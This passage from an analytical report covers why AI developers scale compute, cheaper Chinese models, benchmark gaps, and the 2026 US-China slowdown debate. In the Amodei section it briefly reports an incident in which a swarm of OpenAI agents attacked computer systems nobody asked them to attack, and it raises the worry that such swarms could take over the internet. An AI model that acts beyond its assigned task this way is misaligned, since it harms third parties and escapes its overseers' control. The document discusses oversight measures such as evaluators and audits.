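The weak form could become part of an explanation if a dominant company gained more from scaling than a company with rivals. *Power Couple?*, the March 2026 paper on AI and renewable energy, describes how this could happen. A developer chooses a level of capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. In simplified form, its profit is:

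θ × x^λ − c × k × x^(1+α)

The first term is what customers will pay and the second is the cost of energy. θ is the size of the market, λ sets how quickly the value of a model rises with its capability, and α sets how quickly the compute requirement rises. The price of energy is c, and k is the energy needed at full capability. If λ is greater than 1 + α, value rises faster than cost, so a developer that can profit at the frontier will scale all the way to it.

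Suppose a frontier model would bring in $100 billion and cost $60 billion. A developer with no rivals makes $40 billion. If two developers each build one and split the market evenly, each takes in $50 billion and loses $10 billion, so they can't both profitably stay at the frontier. In the full economic model in *Power Couple?*, competition also makes each developer's revenue rise more slowly as its AI improves. The paper concludes that concentrated rents, the extra profits a company earns when it has little competition, strengthen its incentive to expand compute.

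The consolidation explanation is nearly the reverse of the view that competition drives scaling. If companies scale because they fear their rivals, the leader should slow down when its closest rival gives up, but if they scale because they expect to keep the profits, the leader should carry on or even speed up. No leading American developer has yet left the frontier in a way that would test these predictions.

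The result may also fail to hold in a market as large as today's. In the paper's American example, competition no longer restrains the developers once the market is worth more than about $170 billion, and both go to the frontier. Private AI investment in the United States reached $286 billion in 2025. The finding on competition comes from numerical experiments, and the paper estimates λ from only three years of data for each region.

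*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a theoretical paper from July, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, AI does the work of some employees, so more AI lowers their wages, which in turn lowers the price companies can charge for AI. A monopolist takes its effect on wages into account and produces less AI than small competitors, which ignore theirs. Dominance can therefore encourage or discourage scaling, depending on whether a company profits more from improving its AI or from keeping it scarce.

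Rivalry and the desire for dominance can also work together. Companies may compete so hard because they expect the winner to face little competition afterward. In a contest model, that expectation raises the value of winning, so every company spends more.

### Changing leaders and uncertain profits

Scaling does not seem to give companies lasting power. If it did, the same developer should stay ahead and be able to raise its prices, but the leading model changes often, the price of a given level of ability keeps falling, and Chinese developers release open-weight models months behind the frontier. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well above OpenAI's, although part of the difference came from accounting.

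*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this catching up will continue. It predicts that, because extra compute has diminishing returns, developers with small budgets will approach the leaders' performance even if the leaders increase their compute exponentially faster.

A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), argues that the conclusion depends on what one measures. Suppose a leading model can usually complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, and a cheaper model can usually complete four-hour tasks. If both task lengths grow tenfold, the gap between them grows from 12 hours to 120. But both models will then complete one-hour tasks almost every time, so the gap on those tasks nearly disappears. A company that sells help with short tasks would have little protection from cheap competitors, while one that sells month-long research projects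 might have a great deal. The paper adds that the leaders' compute can keep growing exponentially only if their revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost.

That revenue is far from secure, because Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its payments for computing power are largely fixed, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company with a secure monopoly would face much less risk. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

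Uncertain profits are consistent with the strong form of this explanation, because a company may accept years of risk in the hope of dominating later. But they show that the leading developers don't yet have the power they are seeking if the strong form is right.

Power can concentrate among a few companies even while they compete fiercely. Marciniak observes that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud company, chipmaker or sales channel. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and sells computing power to Anthropic. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and has a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI. Google supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic and has its own models. All three companies will earn money from the AI boom whichever developer is ahead.

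Their power also goes beyond prices. Marciniak uses the term "private governance" for cases where a company decides, through its terms of service, who can get computing power and what they may do with it, and the people affected can neither negotiate nor appeal. This power can persist even if prices keep falling.

This reply is a good argument for the weak form, particularly in cloud services and chips. It explains less about why OpenAI and Anthropic scale, since they pay for both. The three cloud companies also compete with one another, so a large customer like Anthropic can bargain.

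### Power in the hands of governments

Governments gain power from scaling too. The more AI depends on a few chipmakers and very large data centers, the more easily a government can control it by regulating them. The US government decides which countries may buy the best chips, and in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models for 19 days. The Chinese state now owns part of DeepSeek.

The AI Now Institute expects the Trump administration to want favors in return for its support, particularly more national security work. Several companies had already become more open to such work. OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024 to allow military use, Meta offered its Llama models to American security agencies that November, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

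It is much easier to document that governments want to shut out rivals than that companies do. The stated purpose of American chip controls is to deny China certain capabilities, and Amodei openly sought a lasting lead for a coalition of democracies in his 2024 proposal. This motive explains why Washington restricts Chinese developers, but it explains little of why American companies spend so much, since most of the money is private.

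Other governments are trying to reduce their dependence on American companies. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips each. Nvidia encourages such projects, which it calls "sovereign AI", and gains new customers from them. A government that builds its own data centers to avoid relying on Amazon or Microsoft may therefore rely more on Nvidia.

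## What lower-cost models show about the three explanations

Innovation, competition and consolidation of power could each explain why American developers spend so much on computing, so the size of their budgets can't show which matters most. Cheaper models provide better evidence, because the three explanations imply different responses from a company whose rivals get similar results for less money. American companies have faced such rivals since at least January 2025.

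### How developers make models cheaper

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe many of the main cost-saving methods. The largest saving comes from using only part of the model for each token. A "mixture-of-experts" model divides much of its network into small parts called experts, and a router sends each token to the few experts that score highest for it. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. An ordinary model of the same size would use all of them and do roughly 18 times as many calculations per token. V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token, or about 3 percent.

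The router can send most of the work to a few experts, which wastes the rest. DeepSeek monitored each expert's load while training V3, and after every step it slightly lowered the routing scores of overloaded experts.

Developers also save memory and time by storing numbers less precisely. Models commonly use 16 bits for each number. DeepSeek did much of V3's training with 8-bit numbers, and stored the parameters of V4's experts in 4 bits each. Today's chips don't calculate faster with V4's mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers than with 8-bit numbers alone, so for now the 4-bit format mainly saves memory.

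Attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to earlier ones, takes a lot of computing power and memory in long texts because the model keeps a record of all earlier tokens. V3 compresses the record for each token. V4 also merges the records of neighboring tokens, and in some layers it uses only the merged records that seem most relevant. With a million tokens of text, V4 Pro does 27 percent as many calculations per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and its record takes up a tenth of the memory. Better software for running models also helps, and Jin and colleagues cite vLLM, a free program that handles two to four times as much work with a similar wait.

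Developers can distill their own models. DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason. For V4, it trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. Distilling a rival's model is more contentious. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, like Anthropic, had accused Moonshot of doing this.

DeepSeek also improved training by having V3 predict more than one token ahead and by scheduling the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating. The overlap was especially useful because the H800's connections are slow.

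### What the V3 and R1 figures include

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million.

| Stage | Hours of work by one H800 | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

This figure is the estimated cost of renting the chips for one model's final training run. DeepSeek said it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the 2,048 H800s, which would be about $61 million at an illustrative $30,000 each. The table doesn't include the cost of training the R1-series model used to teach V3 to reason.

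The widely reported cost of R1, about $294,000, covers even less. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with the reinforcement learning described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Anyone starting from nothing would also have to pay for V3, which brings the total to almost $5.9 million. The $294,000 figure is plausible, because reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, R1's forerunner, took 3.75 percent as much compute as pretraining, or about $200,000 at V3's rental price, and the rest could pay for R1's other stages.

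Both numbers are reasonable estimates of what a final training run costs. Comparing them with an American company's whole budget is misleading because that budget also pays for failed experiments, staff and the chips that serve customers.

### The market fall of January 2025

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, and it lost almost $600 billion in market value. Investors feared that developers would buy fewer of Nvidia's best chips if they could train excellent models on a few thousand weaker ones. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the loss for American technology stocks at $1 trillion.

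DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier, so the figure wasn't new. R1's performance and the sudden popularity of DeepSeek's app probably made investors take the cost seriously.

The large American companies didn't cut their spending. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced plans for about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025 and Amazon for about $100 billion, both more than in 2024.

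Much the same happened in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 undercut premium American models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and DW reported that it shook financial markets. The largest American companies still kept raising their spending plans.

### How far DeepSeek V4 was behind

CAISI's May 2026 evaluation, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the American frontier, shows how much a cheaper model can lack. In the center's statistical model, every AI model has an ability θ and every task has a difficulty δ. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are:

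odds = e^(θ − δ)

CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It expressed ability in points, and a model with 200 more points has triple the odds of solving a given task.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro 800. The gap of 460 points is 2.3 times 200, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^2.3 times as high, or about 12 times. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which makes anything from about 10 to 16 times plausible. The practical difference depends on the task:

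| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 96% | 99.7% |

CAISI limited its cost comparison to American models that performed about as well as V4 and didn't cost much more per token. GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 points, was the only one that qualified. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher on tasks that both models solved.

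The range is wide partly because the two companies price tokens differently. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input, more than twice OpenAI's $0.75. But it charged less than OpenAI for output, $3.48 instead of $4.50, and about a fifth as much for input that the system had recently processed and stored. An agent that repeatedly rereads a long record of its own work would tend to cost less to run with V4, while a single question about a long document might be cheaper with GPT-5.4 mini.

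This modest advantage was new. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found that they cost more and performed worse than American ones.

### Why other measures showed a small gap

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, estimated that Chinese models performed 9 percent below American models in May 2026 and 6 percent below in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the estimated gap had fallen to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It also cites a gap of 2.7 percent for March from Stanford's AI Index.

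These figures don't necessarily contradict CAISI's, because easy tests hide differences between good models. CAISI's own results include both easy and hard tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC (mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
| SMT (mathematics) | 99% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 44% |
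| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% |

The average gap is 2 percentage points on the mathematics tests and 35 on the other three. An index made up mostly of mathematics tests would show near equality.

Developers can also train toward public tests, deliberately or because the questions end up in their data. CAISI keeps PortBench private for this reason. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one mathematics test, 97.8 to 95.0, but about half as high on PortBench, 41.7 to 80.1. The mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied. But outsiders can't check whether private tests are fair, and CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the contest.

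Estimates of the gap in months also differ. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind in reasoning. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. For open-weight models in general, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

Most measures showed the gap narrowing at the time. Import AI (2026) reported that the British estimate of open models' lag in cybersecurity was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2's overall ability matched that of a six-month-old American model. After Kimi K3's release, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. UK AISI and CAISI had found that hacking was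 an exception.

### The gap in late 2026

By December the gap was growing again on at least one prominent measure, Artificial Analysis' index, which combines many tests. In January, the best Chinese model was four points behind the best American one. On December 8, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the leading Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places.

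The January and December gaps aren't comparable because Artificial Analysis changed the index in late October. The new version gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 63 percent on a test of autonomous research, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent.

The new tests can't explain why the gap on the new version then grew from 12 points to 18 in about six weeks. It grew because the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all just released new models, so the timing of the comparison favored them. Chinese developers were improving too. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored ten points more than GLM-5.3.

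American measures against distillation may have contributed. Zhipu missed a planned November release of a larger model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one source's account of one model, but if it is right, some of the low cost of Chinese models came from access to American ones.

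### Falling prices on both sides

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

Other estimates differ because they use different tests, dates and levels of ability. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. Jin and colleagues cite a Stanford figure showing that the price of matching GPT-3.5, an early model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

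Chinese companies sold their models for much less than American ones at first, but that advantage has shrunk.

| Date | Chinese model | American or closed model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | R1: $2.19 | OpenAI's o1: $60 | Per million output tokens |
| April 2026 | V4 Pro and two others: half to one-sixth of the price | Leading closed models with comparable scores | Relative price |
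| July 2026 | GLM-5.2: $0.32 | Three models: $0.21 to $0.31 | Per task |
| December 2026 | GLM-5.4, 42 points: $5.08 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 57 points: $1.01 | Per task |

The 2025 prices come from *DeepSeek is open-access and the next AI disrupter for radiology*, the April comparison from Artificial Analysis (2026), the July figures from Artificial Analysis, and the December ones from Huxiu. The measures differ, so the table shows a direction rather than a precise trend. A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive per task if it uses many of them. GLM-5.4 is an unusually unfavorable example for China, and many developers still choose Chinese models. China Daily reported in October that V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

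American companies also released models that cost less per task than their own earlier ones. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). That month Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which scored higher than its predecessor and cost about 17 percent less per task.

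### Why cheaper AI can raise total spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal, because they made it worthwhile to use steam for more purposes. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked this "Jevons paradox" at the time of the January 2025 market fall. He had an interest in reassuring shareholders, but the argument is sound if demand responds strongly enough to price.

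How strongly it has to respond is easy to calculate. Economists describe the response with a number called the elasticity, ε. If the elasticity is constant and the price falls by a factor of k, use rises by a factor of k^ε and total spending changes by a factor of k^(ε − 1). For a 13-fold fall in price:

| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 times as much | Falls by 40% |
| 1 | 13 times as much | Stays the same |
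| 1.2 | 22 times as much | Rises by 67% |

There are good reasons to expect an elasticity above 1 for AI. A company that pays little for each step can let an agent work for hours, or have several agents attempt the same problem. DeepSeek presented V4's more efficient attention as a way to make long tasks and longer reasoning more practical. Longer tasks and reasoning would use up some of the compute saved.

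Many customers also respond to lower prices by moving to a better model. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task, more than eight times as much as GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's revenue was growing rapidly. *The Price of Progress* found that the best models relied on rising costs even as older levels of performance became cheaper. But revenue growth doesn't measure the price elasticity of demand, because the models were also improving, which would have increased use even at constant prices.

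### Why cheap imitation doesn't make the frontier cheap

A developer that arrives later saves money because the cost of a given ability falls over time. V4 Pro matched GPT-5 eight months late. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, it falls by a factor of 13^(8/12), or about 5.5, in eight months. A follower could therefore offer GPT-5's ability for less than a fifth of the original cost without being more efficient than its rivals. CAISI largely controlled for this effect by comparing V4 with an American model of similar ability on sale at the same time, and most of the price difference disappeared.

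Followers can also see which ideas work, as DeepSeek could after OpenAI released o1. They avoid paying for many failed attempts, and they can learn from published papers and by training their models on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* tries to measure this "catch-up" progress, the fall in the cost of reaching a level that some model has already reached. It found that the cost fell 16- to 26-fold a year at several levels of ability. The estimate leaves out many closed models, but it suggests that the cost of catching up falls much faster than methods in general improve. Most estimates put that general improvement at roughly threefold a year.

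American companies may still have wasted a good deal of money, and DeepSeek's engineering was more than imitation. If a developer with a small budget repeatedly reached new abilities first, that would be strong evidence that reaching the frontier could have cost much less. There are hints of this, since GLM-5.2 reached the top of a ranking for agentic coding, and Chinese and American models have traded first place on some overall rankings since early 2025. But those leads were short, and the widest gaps in late 2026 were on the long, difficult tasks that frontier developers were spending most to improve.

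DeepSeek, the company best known for economizing on compute, used much of what it saved to train a larger model. Between V3 and V4 Pro, it increased the number of parameters used per token from 37 billion to 49 billion and the number of training tokens from 14.8 trillion to 33 trillion. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the product of these two numbers, so pretraining V4 Pro took about three times as many calculations as pretraining V3.

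### What each explanation predicts

Spending on computing rose after January 2025, which suggests that lower-cost models had not made large computing budgets pointless. The increase is consistent with all three explanations.

| Explanation | Prediction when models get cheaper | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Developers use the savings to build better models | DeepSeek scaled up, and the best American models kept improving |
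| Competition | Companies cut prices and release models sooner | Prices fell quickly, and OpenAI brought releases forward after R1 |
| Consolidation, strong form | Leaders keep prices high or shut out cheap rivals | Prices fell, but OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder |
| Consolidation, weak form | Chip and cloud companies gain whoever sells the models | Cloud demand kept growing |

The innovation explanation predicts that a better method will make compute more valuable, and the way both rich and poor developers have scaled fits that prediction.

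Prices are the best evidence for competition. A company without rivals could use cheaper methods, but it would have much less reason to pass the savings on to customers. In July 2026, OpenAI, Meta and xAI were selling models at or below GLM-5.2's price per task, which had been set a week earlier. They can't have developed those models in a week, though they could have adjusted the prices.

Chinese developers probably created some of this pressure, since their open-weight models limit what others can charge for similar ability. Competition from them explains less of the price cuts on the most capable models. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol was already 10 points ahead of every Chinese model and much cheaper than GLM-5.4, so OpenAI faced stronger competition from Anthropic and Google.

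Low-cost models count most against the strong form of the consolidation explanation, because it depends on barriers that their developers have repeatedly overcome. The best evidence for it is the effort to keep cheap rivals out. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the heads of American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as a serious threat. But Mozilla has long promoted open software, and a company might oppose open weights on safety grounds. Any company would also try to stop competitors from copying its product. A company could still be using low prices to gain dominance by selling below cost until its rivals gave up, but outsiders can't tell because they don't know what each answer costs to produce.

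Lower-cost models count less against the weak form, because they also need chips. CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia's H200s and B200s in the cloud, so even a free Chinese model can bring in money for American suppliers. That could change as Chinese chips improve. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without Nvidia hardware, and that the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter within weeks.

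## Whether the United States or China could slow down without the other

Chinese developers can stay within months of the frontier on smaller budgets, so an American company that slows down has to expect both American and Chinese rivals to keep going. Each government would likewise find it easier to restrain its own developers if it knew the other would do the same, and each judges the other's plans partly by what politicians there say.

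### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Suppose Washington builds a huge data center because it fears Chinese cyberattacks. Beijing can see the building by satellite but not the reason for it, and Washington could use the chips inside to plan attacks as well as stop them. Beijing builds its own data center, which convinces Washington that its fear was justified. Both governments have spent heavily without becoming safer, although neither intended to attack.

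The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when the side that acts first gains a lot. Both conditions may apply to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis.

If China's leaders were determined to dominate the world with AI whatever the United States did, the rivalry would not be a security dilemma, and American restraint would only help them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and so advises the United States not to provoke China.

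### From American words to Chinese policy and back

Critics of the race narrative often claim that it is self-fulfilling. Their claim has five steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Step | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| American officials call AI a race that one country will win | In 2024 a commission set up by Congress proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI | None, since the statements are public |
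| The talk changes American policy | Washington restricted chip sales | Officials also had military reasons |
| Chinese leaders conclude that America wants to hold China back | The Five-Year Plan warns of "hegemony" | The warning is also useful at home |
| China changes its policy | It put more effort into making its own chips | It already wanted a chip industry, and there is little sign of a state race to AGI |
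| Americans cite China's progress as proof of a race | R1 and Kimi K3 both prompted warnings against regulation | Chinese companies might have built these models anyway |

Paul Triolo's essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in the Cairo Review, supports the claim that race talk changed American policy. Triolo describes zero-sum thinking about AGI and traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by controlling access to computing power.

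The claim depends most on whether China changed its policy, and the evidence on that question concerns chips rather than AGI. It also shows that Beijing reacted more to American actions than to American words. Sanctions and export controls would have hurt Chinese companies just as much without any American talk of a race. The best evidence that the words mattered on their own is one Chinese participant's remark in 2025 that the AI Action Plan had made it harder to argue for safety guardrails. Race talk therefore probably affects Beijing mainly by helping to justify controls in Washington.

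The cycle may not have started in Washington either, since American fears of losing date from the year of China's 2017 plan.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

Restraint should reassure China if threats provoke it. The US government has not tried this with AI, but on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of American AI companies asked for something like it. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked Washington to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates the start of the public argument to that resignation.

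Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. He was worried by the recent speed-up in AI research and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

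Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson also objected.

Supporters and opponents of a slowdown both cited China. Trump said slowing down would help China. Zuckerberg had called in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Amodei used China to argue against a complete pause, but he also thought coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that democracies must lead in AI. People who agree that China must not win can therefore disagree about how long the American lead is, whether China would slow down too, and how dangerous the next models will be.

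Chinese state media called Amodei's September proposal a strategy of containment, which counts against the hope that American restraint would reassure China. But the proposal was a poor test of that hope, because it came from a company, which can't make promises for Washington, and because it combined slower American progress with a demand to keep advanced chips from China. Beijing could be fairly sure that Washington would restrict chips, but much less sure that American developers would slow down.

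In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve later ones, so that people had time to study it first.

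According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supported the three chip measures in the defense bill for that reason. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wanted rules to protect it from competitors.

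### What one company's delay achieves

Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

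Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead that long. But the United States loses less than that when only one company waits, because OpenAI or Google can stay ahead of China in the meantime. For the same reason, one company's delay does little to slow frontier development.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used, estimated the effect of the six-week delay with a model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The postponement is so short because Anthropic would keep doing research during the delay and could use better methods once training starts.

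By the same model, waiting periods would do more, because they would apply to every new model:

| Wait before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed for all frontier companies | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

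These are medians of wide ranges. The second row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about acting alone. If one of the model's three companies cuts its capability research to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas a common rule lowers it to 6 percent. Gan warns that real rivals might not slow down at all.

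Amodei's answer to this is what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people turn down another company's job offer, he asks them to tell that company which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and he says the company then becomes more interested in the practice. There is some support for this in what happened in September, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and, later that month, five other companies promised to use outside evaluators. But an evaluator costs a company little, while a delay can lose it customers, so rivals have less reason to copy a delay.

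### The White House accord

The five companies were Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. On September 29 their chief executives joined Amodei and Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats.
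- **An internal team** to make sure that the controls work.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that is independent of the company.
- **An independent board committee** to oversee the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results, and does not address how fast they develop AI. It includes a statement that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

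Gan thinks the accord could make AI safer but would not slow the race. In the model, if audits lead every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, capability research also rises, from 50 to 75 percent, because speed has become less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent.

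Trump could sign the accord while rejecting a slowdown because the accord does not limit the speed of AI development. It also does not bind any Chinese company, so the objection that China would keep going still applies.

### The antitrust lawsuit

Companies that agree to slow down together may also violate American antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because customers then get less or pay more. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on September 18, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. That may be hard to prove, since executives can favor the same policy without having agreed on anything.

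Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Gan notes that existing law already allows some joint research and standard-setting if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. Sharing safety tests fits that category more easily than agreeing to delay model releases. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

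If Congress limited the pace of AI development, companies would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with one another. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a legal reason to ask for regulation, whatever they think of China.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but not to slow its development. American and Chinese officials talked about AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later Xi visited Washington, where he and Trump agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

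Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that Xi wanted AI to develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

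On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". It also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

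Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". But Xi called for coordination on AI safety while Trump opposed global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

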